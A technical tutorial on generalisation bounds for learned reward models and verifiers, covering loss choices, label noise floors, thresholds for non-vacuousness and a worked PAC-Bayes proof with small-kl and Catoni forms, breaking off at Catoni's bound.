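# Non-vacuous generalisation bounds for learned reward and verifier models

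## Reward models, verifiers and their errors

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a score to an output, usually a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on a finite set of human or automatic judgements, then rely on its scores for outputs that nobody has judged. A verifier judges only whether an answer, or a single step of a solution, is correct. Developers use both to pick the best of several answers and to train the language model, called the policy, that writes them.

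A generalisation bound for a reward model or verifier is a mathematically guaranteed upper limit on how often the network will be wrong on new data from the same source as its training data. Anyone with the training data can compute the quantities it depends on. For networks with billions of weights, most of these bounds are vacuous, meaning the limit is so high that it excludes nothing. Non-vacuous bounds still need careful reading, because "wrong" can mean several things for a network that outputs scores.

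The running example is a reward model with seven billion weights, trained on 100,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, a person marked the better answer. After training, the model still scores the rejected answer higher in 5,000 pairs, or 5%.

### Training on comparisons

Write r(x, y) for the score that the model gives to output y on prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂:

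P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward model r assigns each output a score, and the logistic function σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first output is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the preferred output and y_l the rejected one. A pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a loss of about 0.05, while the same margin in the wrong direction has a loss of about 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

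OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt resemble each other, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

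The Bradley–Terry model makes assumptions that real preferences often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, one number per output determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and pairs are independent. For a bound on the rate of misordered pairs, the first three matter less than independence, which most bounds use in their proofs. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scoring rule can order all three pairs correctly, so the error rate cannot reach zero, but a bound on it can still hold.

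### Training on right and wrong answers

When answers can be checked, a verifier can learn from labels on single outputs. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems of which 7,500 were for training. They fine-tuned a language model on the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct. They then trained the verifier to output a probability p that a solution is correct, by minimising −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y = 1 for a correct solution and y = 0 for an incorrect one. Such a verifier is called an outcome verifier, or outcome reward model. Cobbe and colleagues preferred a version that makes a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human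 Feedback* (2025) explains, training gives every token in a solution the label of the whole solution.

A process reward model (PRM) applies much the same loss to each step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60. They labelled steps only up to the first incorrect one. Other developers do the same, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason in a footnote, which is that it is no longer clear what it means for a later step to be correct once a solution has gone wrong. A PRM's error rate therefore often covers only the steps up to the first mistake.

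### Where the labels come from

People disagree about which answer is better. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time in the InstructGPT project and 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In the summarisation work, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. People also disagree about mathematical solutions. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' own step labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30% of the solutions annotated for ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-marked first errors in mathematical solutions, were discarded because annotators disagreed too much.

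Labelling solution steps by sampling continuations costs less than labelling them by hand. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a language model finish a solution several times from a given step and checked the final answers. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the fraction that do. On 160 steps that the researchers also checked by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, probably because more attempts give a capable model more chances to recover from a bad step.

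Sampled labels record whether a particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares these labels with the verdicts of a large language model judge on 860,000 examples. Keeping only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the error left about 40% of them.

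Formal tools avoid this noise in the domains they cover. Kamoi and colleagues had two language models write solutions in formal notation and labelled 40,000 steps with Z3, an automatic logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. Z3 checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false; if that is impossible, the step is valid. The labels are accurate, but they concern formal proofs, and people mostly use PRMs on solutions in ordinary language. Some of the skill transfers. After a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the formal data, its chance of scoring a random correct step above a random incorrect one on ProcessBench rose from 67% to 77%. A generalisation bound computed on formal steps would not by itself have predicted this improvement, because the ProcessBench solutions came from a different source.

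### Four losses

A bound always concerns one particular loss, and the literature on reward models and verifiers uses at least four.

| Loss | Value on one example | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking error | 1 if the model fails to score the preferred output higher, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Step classification error | 1 if the score, cut at a threshold, disagrees with the step's label, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
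| Absolute error | Distance between a score in [0, 1] and a label of 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label | 0 to infinity |

Ranking error is one minus pairwise accuracy, which reward-model benchmarks report. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines pairwise accuracy formally. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) defines step classification error for process reward models (PRMs). *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses absolute error.

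Training almost always minimises log loss, which has no upper limit because a single confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. The simplest bounds need a loss between 0 and 1, so theorists tend to bound a different quantity from the one that training minimised, as Song and colleagues do.

The losses constrain each other loosely. A misordered pair has a log loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so the ranking error is at most the average log loss divided by 0.69. If the model in the example had an average log loss of 0.15, this would guarantee a ranking error below 22%, when the actual error is 5%. Similarly, a wrong classification at a threshold of one half means an absolute error of at least one half, so the classification error is at most twice the average absolute error. There is no useful conversion the other way. For example, a PRM that gives 0.6 to every correct step and 0.4 to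 every incorrect one classifies perfectly but has an absolute error of 0.4.

Some theory also uses the squared distance between the model's score and a "true" reward. A lemma in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing this distance lowers an upper bound on misordered pairs. But comparisons do not reveal the true reward, so in practice nobody can compute the distance from preference data, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) acknowledge in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

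### Error on the training data and error on new data

The empirical error is the average loss on the examples that go into the bound, usually the training set. In the example it is 5%. The population error is the expected loss on a new prompt, pair of answers and label drawn from the same distribution. Nobody can observe it directly. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the empirical error.

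Held-out error, the average loss on examples that played no part in training or choosing a model, estimates the model's expected loss on new examples. The data needs to be split carefully. For InstructGPT, the researchers split it by user so that no customer's prompts appeared on both sides. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) set aside 2.5% of 7,500 mathematics questions, fewer than 200, to validate its verifier. If developers use a validation set like that to choose between versions of a model, the chosen version's error on it is no longer a true held-out error, because those examples influenced the choice.

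Bounds usually assume that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Song and colleagues state this assumption for triples of question, reasoning path and label. A randomly drawn training set may be unrepresentative, and every bound allows for this with a confidence parameter δ. With δ = 0.05, the computed bound is false for at most 5% of the training sets one might draw. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy also depends on the prompts and outputs used to measure it. A policy in training may produce outputs that look little like the benchmark's.

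If the scoring rule in the example had been fixed before the pairs were collected, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, would put the rule's population error below 5.4% with 95% confidence. That argument fails for a trained model because its weights were chosen using these same pairs. Among a vast number of possible networks, some will order the training pairs well by luck, so a generalisation bound has to include a penalty for that freedom of choice.

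Classical bounds cover every network that training could have produced, which makes them far too loose to be useful for a network with billions of weights. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of networks is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For dimension d and n examples, the resulting bound on the gap grows roughly as √(d/n). In standard architectures d is at least of the order of the number of weights, so seven billion weights and 100,000 pairs give a bound of about 265 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best network in the class can match random labels on the actual inputs. One of the inequalities in *VeriBound* adds twice this complexity to the empirical error. If the class contains every setting of the weights, some network in it can match any labelling of 100,000 inputs, which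 makes the complexity one half and the added term 1. Both measures are also the same whether the developers trained on careful labels or shuffled ones, so they do not depend on which model training found.

### Error against the labels and error against the truth

A low training error shows that a model fits its training labels. A generalisation bound addresses whether that fit carries over to new examples, but not whether the labels are right. Population error compares the model with the labels that the same process would produce on new examples, so a bound can be valid even if the model has learned its labellers' mistakes.

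The proof of a lemma by Rahman and Alsharari shows that a model's error against the labels and its error against the truth differ by at most the share of wrong labels. The lemma states an equality, which the proof does not support. Suppose 14% of the labels in the example were wrong, the rate that Wang and colleagues found for sampled step labels. A model that disagrees with 5% of the labels would then disagree with the truth on between 9% and 19% of the training pairs, and adding more pairs would not narrow that range.

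Disagreement among labellers also limits how low the population error can go. If a fraction q of the labellers takes the minority view on a pair, two random labellers disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), and even the best scoring rule contradicts a fresh label with probability q. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies an average q of at least 16%. The population error on such labels cannot be below 16%, so a model with a training error of 5% would have a gap of at least 11 points and would have memorised individual judgements.

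Zhang and colleagues compared labelling methods by training PRMs on the same 860,000 examples with two sets of labels. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where the score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Labels from a language-model judge gave an average score of 46.5, and labels from sampled continuations gave 40.1. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 56.5, but the solutions it was trained on also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

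Human labels may be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the same group of labellers to train and evaluate its models, a practice it called "perilous". Good results showed that the models had fitted those labellers' judgements, but not that the judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

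## When a bound is vacuous, non-vacuous or useful

A bound is vacuous if it rules out no possible value of the loss. For an error rate, that means a bound of 1 or more. A bound is non-vacuous if it is below some trivial value of the loss, but the term means little unless the author states that value. A bound is useful if it is low enough to change a decision, such as whether to deploy a reward model.

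Suppose the bound for the example reward model, which misorders 5% of its training pairs, is 0.6. This is below 1, so it excludes error rates above 60%. But a coin toss misorders only half of all pairs, so the bound does not show that the model has learned anything.

### The trivial value depends on the loss

A model that has no information about the labels can have a loss well below the maximum. If it predicts 0.5 every time, its absolute error is 0.5 and its log loss is 0.69. Its Brier score, the average squared distance between the predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1, is 0.25.

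The smaller of two bounds can therefore be the weaker guarantee. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) reports bounds for five language models that judge whether an answer is safe. With 792 training examples from Egida, a benchmark of attempts to make models misbehave, the best bounds on the error rate ran from 0.360 to 0.395, well below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. The bounds on the Brier score for the same judges were lower, from 0.307 to 0.337, but a judge that always answered 50% would have a better Brier score of 0.25.

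Unbalanced labels lower the trivial value further. If 90% of steps are correct, a verifier that always answers "correct" has an error of 0.10, so a bound of 0.12 does not show that a trained verifier is any better. A verifier that always gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.33.

Imbalance also inflates agreement between labellers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the answers fell into the "fully supported" category. Judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time.

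### A ladder of thresholds

The possible standards can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest. The table's figures for existing models and for decisions are invented, as is the assumption that people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs.

| A bound has to beat | Ranking error on pairs | Step error when 90% of steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum of the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
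| The majority class, or a simple rule | 0.40 (always choose the longer answer) | 0.10 (always answer "correct") |
| An existing model | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| The error that a decision allows | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If developers shuffle the order of the two answers in each pair, there is no majority class, so a simple rule serves as the baseline instead. A bound of 0.30 for the example model would beat the first three thresholds for pairs, but it would not justify replacing the existing model.

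Published claims of non-vacuousness use different standards. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the lowest, a bound below 1. They were the first to meet it for networks with far more weights than training examples; Langford and Caruana had met it in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They then made each network stochastic, so that it drew its weights at random from around the trained values for every prediction. The bounds on the stochastic networks' error ran from 0.161 to 0.223, roughly five to six times their test errors of about 0.03 but still below the chance error of about 0.5. When they trained a network on random labels, the bound rose to 1.352, as it should have,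 because the network was wrong on half of the test images.

A non-vacuous bound can still be very weak. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned their judges in several ways, including LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Every bound for ordinary LoRA was 1.000, which they called vacuous. LoRA-XS, a more compact variant, had bounds of 0.961 to 0.996 on Egida. These are non-vacuous only in the sense of being below 1, and the judges' test errors were much lower, between 0.138 and 0.163.

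In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) count a bound as non-vacuous if it is better than random guessing. Their models predicted the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a random guess is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. For a model with 124 million weights, they proved an error of at most 96.41%. This bound is non-vacuous by their standard, but it guarantees only that the model gets about one token in 28 right. A model that always predicted "the" might do as well, since "the" makes up around one word in twenty of ordinary English.

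The strictest of these definitions comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They give lower bounds on a trained model's accuracy and call them non-vacuous for "outperforming both random guess and the base model" (the model before this training). In their main results, the bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9% to 51%. In a control experiment with a smaller model, the bounds were slightly better than random guessing but below the base model's accuracy, so they meet Lotfi and colleagues' standard but not this one. Their usage is not uniform, because they describe bounds below zero as vacuous in the caption to the chart of control experiments.

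Some authors don't specify a threshold. Rahman and Alsharari describe their bounds for process reward models as tight to within a small constant factor. If the factor were three and the true error 0.2, the bound would be 0.6, which is worse than chance.

The models in this work have grown from 2.4 million weights in 2017 to 849 million for Lotfi and colleagues, four billion for Zhu and colleagues and eight billion for Lamb and colleagues. In the last two, most of the weights stayed frozen. Lamb and colleagues' smallest update to one eight-billion-weight judge consists of 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale. The bound covers the whole judge, but its penalty depends on those few trained numbers.

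### False acceptances and false rejections

An overall error rate combines two kinds of mistake. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes an incorrect step and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. If a share π of all steps is incorrect, then

error = π × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − π) × (false rejection rate).

With π = 0.1, a bound of 0.05 on the overall error keeps the false rejection rate below 5.6%, but the verifier could still pass half of all incorrect steps. The guarantee is weaker for incorrect steps because they are rarer, yet catching them is usually the reason for having a verifier. Lamb and colleagues bound only the overall error, so their figures do not separately limit how often a judge accepts unsafe answers and how often it rejects safe ones.

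Separate guarantees require one bound computed on the incorrect steps and another on the correct ones. Giving each of them half of δ keeps the chance that either fails at 5%. The sample size in each bound is then the number of examples in that class. For a verifier tested on n fresh incorrect steps, Lamb and colleagues give an inequality that applies here:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

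The bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, where q is the observed false acceptance rate. If the steps are independent, setting δ = 0.025 and solving for n gives the following values of n.

| Observed false acceptance rate | Bound wanted | Incorrect steps needed | All steps needed, if 10% are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 72 | 720 |
| 0% | 1% | 368 | 3,680 |
| 5% | 10% | 221 | 2,210 |
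| 5% | 6% | about 3,900 | about 39,000 |

A bound computed on the training data needs many more examples of the rarer class, because it also includes a penalty for fitting the weights to that data, and only the rarer class can offset the penalty. For a weight update that takes just 80 bits to write down, a guarantee of 10% from an observed rate of 5% would need about 4,300 incorrect steps by Lamb and colleagues' formula, instead of 221.

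### The floor under noisy labels

A bound can be high because labellers disagree, even when the model generalises well. Disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers, for example, keeps the population error against their labels at 16% or more. A bound that holds cannot be lower than the population error, so no model and no amount of data could bring it down to 10% on those labels. If the bound were 22%, the model could account for at most 6 percentage points of the error.

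More recent preference data has the same problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four judges per pair, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Pairs where every preference was slight or a tie were not counted as disagreements. When four annotators disagree, any ordering of the answers contradicts at least one of them, so the floor for MultiPref, measured against one randomly chosen annotator, is roughly 0.39 × ¼, or 10%. The same calculation with five annotators gives about 5% for HelpSteer2.

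The real floors are probably higher, since four people can agree by chance on a pair that a larger group would disagree about. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with a related bias in estimating the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting emotion labels from only a few annotations per item.

More careful annotators would not remove most of this disagreement. Over 75% of the disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* involved matters such as answer length or complexity, or prompts that people could reasonably read in different ways. Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, cites one project that asked for graded scores and found agreement barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another project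 used yes-or-no checklists and reached about 89% agreement. A developer can therefore lower the floor by asking a simpler question, but the bound then applies to the answers to that question.

Estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable labelling errors, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the examples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The two highest figures are doubtful because such tools rely on a trained model's predictions, so a flag may reflect the model's error rather than the annotator's.

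Noise affects bounds on the error against the truth differently, because it adds a term to them. Pan and colleagues prove such a bound and call the term the "irreducible noise barrier". For an error rate, this term equals the share of wrong labels. With SHP's estimated 48%, the bound would be at least 48%, just below chance, even if the model made no errors on its training data.

### Tight bounds and bounds that rank models

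A tight bound is close to the population error, but it may not rank models correctly by always giving the better model the lower bound. Bounds within 0.01 of the population error could still put two similar models in the wrong order. A loose bound that always exceeded the population error by 0.4 would rank models perfectly but could never show that one was accurate enough to deploy. Bounds of 0.17 and 0.20 don't prove that the first model is better, since the second model's population error might be 0.10, so researchers have to check rankings against test results.

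Lamb and colleagues' results on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark with about 300,000 training examples, illustrate both properties. With the most compact kind of weight update, the bounds for the five judges were between 0.169 and 0.226, all within 0.02 of the test errors, and they ranked the judges correctly apart from one tie. The same five models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA had lower test errors, between 0.140 and 0.146, but their bounds were all 1.000. A developer who used the bound to choose between the two versions of any of these models would have picked the less accurate one.

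Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern. Their bounds ranked three compressed versions of a language model in the same order as validation loss did. The uncompressed model had a much lower validation loss than the best compressed one (4.35 against 10.53 bits per token), but its bound was vacuous, at 70.76 bits. In both studies, the bounds ranked similarly compressed models well but failed between groups with different levels of compression, because the penalty for a longer description outweighed the gain in accuracy.

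Better compression can narrow that gap. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduces a way to describe a trained language model in fewer bits. Among models trained on the same two billion tokens, larger ones had both better bounds under this method and lower true test loss. Bounds based on rounding the weights to fewer bits were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

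## The PAC-Bayes inequality and how it is proved

Many non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, including those of Dziugaite and Roy, use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution over models instead of a single model. Developers fix a prior distribution P over models before they see the data used to compute the bound. After training, they choose a posterior distribution Q, which should favour models that fit the data. L(h) is the population error of a model h, and L̂(h) is its empirical error. L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the averages of these errors over models drawn from Q.

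Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the n training examples (at least eight) are independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

The KL term, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that have low probability under P.

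The inequality holds for all posteriors Q at once, so developers may choose Q by any method, including ordinary training. But it limits only the average error of models drawn from Q, as *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out, and one of those models could be much worse. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) proves a related bound for a single model h drawn at random from Q, with ln(Q(h)/P(h)) in place of the KL term.

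### From counting models to the KL term

In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality gave a bound of 5.4% for one scoring rule fixed in advance. Suppose developers had instead fixed 1,000 rules in advance and kept the best one, which also misordered 5% of the pairs. If they allow each rule's bound to fail with probability δ/1,000, the chance that any of the bounds fails is still at most δ. This argument is called a union bound. With M rules, the penalty becomes √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), and the bound for 1,000 rules is 5.7%.

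Counting stops working for large networks. If each of seven billion weights could take only two values, the penalty would be about 156.

But the shares of δ need not be equal. If rule h receives the share δP(h), then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln M in its penalty. Rules that the developers favoured in advance get smaller penalties, but they cannot all have high probability, because the probabilities add up to 1. The KL term extends this weighting to infinite sets of models and to posteriors that spread over many of them. If P is uniform over M rules and Q is uniform over K of them, the KL term is ln(M/K), so it shrinks as the posterior covers more rules.

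### The proof

The following proof, which Alquier credits to Catoni, begins with one model h chosen without looking at the data. Hoeffding's lemma limits how far its empirical error is likely to fall below its population error. For any positive number λ,

E_S[exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)),

where E_S is the average over possible training sets. The exponential magnifies large gaps, so a limit on its average means that large gaps are rare. Independence matters here because it lets the average split into a product of n factors, one for each example. The range of the loss matters because it keeps each factor below exp(λ²/(8n²)).

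The next step averages both sides over models drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the two averages on the left can change places:

E_S[E_{h∼P} exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

If developers chose P after seeing the sample, P could favour models whose empirical errors happened to be low, and the lemma does not cover models chosen that way.

Markov's inequality then turns an average into a probability. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

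ln E_{h∼P} exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

So far the argument concerns only the prior. A change of measure, due to Donsker and Varadhan, carries it over to the posterior. For any bounded function f of the model and any Q,

E_{h∼Q} f(h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_{h∼P} exp(f(h)).

If Q puts all its probability on one model h, this merely says that the average of exp(f) over P is at least P(h)·exp(f(h)), which is true because the other models contribute positive amounts. For a general Q, let P_f be the distribution proportional to P(h)·exp(f(h)). Expanding the definition of the KL divergence gives

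KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_{h∼Q} f(h) + ln E_{h∼P} exp(f(h)),

and the left side is never negative. Setting f(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)), combining the result with Markov's inequality and dividing by λ gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that depends only on P and the sample. So unless the sample is one of the unlucky ones, the bound holds for every Q, however the developers chose it.

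### Why λ cannot be chosen afterwards

This inequality still contains λ. The value that minimises the right side is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which would give a penalty of √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), slightly smaller than the theorem's. But this value depends on Q, which depends on the sample, and the proof requires λ to be fixed before the sample is drawn.

For each fixed λ, the samples on which the bound fails have a total probability of at most δ. These samples differ between values of λ, so the probability that the bound fails for at least one of the values that might be chosen can exceed δ. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) identifies papers by Guedj and Pujol and by Hellström and Durisi that choose λ after seeing the data without accounting for this. Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs.

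Song and colleagues make the same mistake in the proof of their bound for process reward models, published in May 2025. Their theorem has the square-root form, with ln(n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ) and n − 1 in place of n. They apply Markov's inequality for a single λ and then optimise λ. The value they give, 4√((n − 1)/2), omits the KL term and does not minimise the bound. For 100,000 examples and a KL term of 2,000 nats, it is about 894, and substituting it into their inequality gives a vacuous bound of 2.24 on the generalisation gap, while their theorem gives 0.100. The theorem is standard and correct, and for eight or more examples it follows from the small-kl form below.

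Developers can repair the argument by listing a grid of k values of λ in advance and allowing each a failure probability of δ/k. They may then use whichever value gives the lowest bound, but this adds ln k to the KL term, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows for a related inequality.

Alquier compares two grids of λ values. Using the whole numbers from 1 to n adds ln n to the KL term, or 11.5 nats for 100,000 examples. Using the powers of e up to n adds only 2.5 nats, because there are just twelve of them, so Alquier recommends that grid. When the KL term is 2,000 nats, though, the spacing of the grid affects the bound more than the added nats do. The best λ is about 40,000, and the best power of e is about 60,000. With an empirical error of 0.05, the bound is 0.158 for the powers of e and 0.150 for the whole numbers. A grid whose values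 increase by 10% at a time also gives 0.150, and it adds less than 5 nats.

The list of λ values can be infinite if the shares of δ shrink fast enough. Banerjee and Montúfar, in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021), give the j-th value a share of 6δ/(π²j²), and these shares add up to δ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues instead divide up the possible outcomes. They round the KL term up to a whole number and find the best λ for each number from 1 to n, and the union bound adds a term of about ln n. This works even when the best λ has no closed-form expression.

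### The small-kl form

The small-kl form avoids λ by measuring the gap differently. For error rates q and p, let

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the function in the earlier inequality for a verifier tested on fresh steps. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a paper that others cite with the date 2004, proves that for any fixed model and n ≥ 8,

E_S[exp(n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)))] ≤ 2√n.

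Losses between 0 and 1 satisfy this as well as losses of exactly 0 or 1, so it also covers absolute error. Averaging over P, Markov's inequality and the change of measure work as before, with f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). Because kl is convex, its value at the average errors is at most its average value. The result is

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The bound on L(Q) is the largest p for which kl(L̂(Q)‖p) does not exceed the right side. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by numerical search. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives the square-root form stated at the start of the section, which is therefore never tighter than the small-kl form.

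Maurer replaced the ln(2n) term in an older version of the inequality with ln(2√n). He showed that the new term is close to the best this proof can achieve, because for losses of 0 or 1 the average that he bounds above by 2√n is also at least √n. He considered Markov's inequality the loosest step. For 100,000 examples, ln(2√n) is only 6.4 nats, so in large problems the KL term determines how tight the bound is.

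Developers who collect labels in batches may want to recompute the bound after each batch and stop when it is low enough. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite a version that allows this because it holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. It replaces 2√n with √(π(n + 1)), which is smaller except for very small samples, so repeated checking does not loosen the bound as long as the prior stays fixed.

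### The example worked both ways

Suppose the developers of the example reward model find a posterior with an empirical error of 0.05 and a KL term of 2,000 nats. That is about 2,900 bits, very little for a model with seven billion weights, and ordinary training of all the weights would not produce it. With δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is 9.4, so

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n = 2,009.4/100,000 = 0.0201.

In the square-root form, the penalty is √(0.0201/2), or 0.100, and the bound is 0.150. In the small-kl form, kl(0.05‖p) is 0.0070 at p = 0.08 and reaches the permitted value of 0.0201 at p = 0.106, so the bound is 0.106. At p = 0.150, kl(0.05‖p) is 0.0507, two and a half times the permitted value, but Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.0200.

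The advantage of the small-kl form depends on the empirical error. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Empirical error | Square-root bound | Small-kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.288 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The number of errors in n independent trials with error rate p has variance np(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and small when p is near zero. The square-root form allows for the greatest variance whatever the error rate, while the small-kl form adjusts to the error rate.

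Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive an explicit formula that makes the effect visible. Writing C for the 0.0201 above,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + C + √(2·L̂(Q)·C).

In the example, this bound is 0.115, slightly above the exact small-kl bound. If the empirical error is zero, the bound reduces to C, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for a fixed KL term. Doubling the data then nearly halves the bound, whereas the square-root form needs about four times the data to halve. Alquier prints an older formula of this type with 2n where the derivation gives n. The printed version would give 0.102 here, which is lower than the small-kl bound it is supposed to follow from.

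A verifier trained on accurate labels therefore gains more from the small-kl form than a reward model trained on preferences that annotators disagree about. With labels as noisy as InstructGPT's, a model that does not memorise individual judgements will have an empirical error of around 16% or more, and at such error rates the two forms differ by only about 0.01 or 0.02.

### Catoni's form

In his monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), Catoni keeps λ but obtains a tighter bound than the one proved above. For any λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

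L(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−λL̂(Q)/n − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)].

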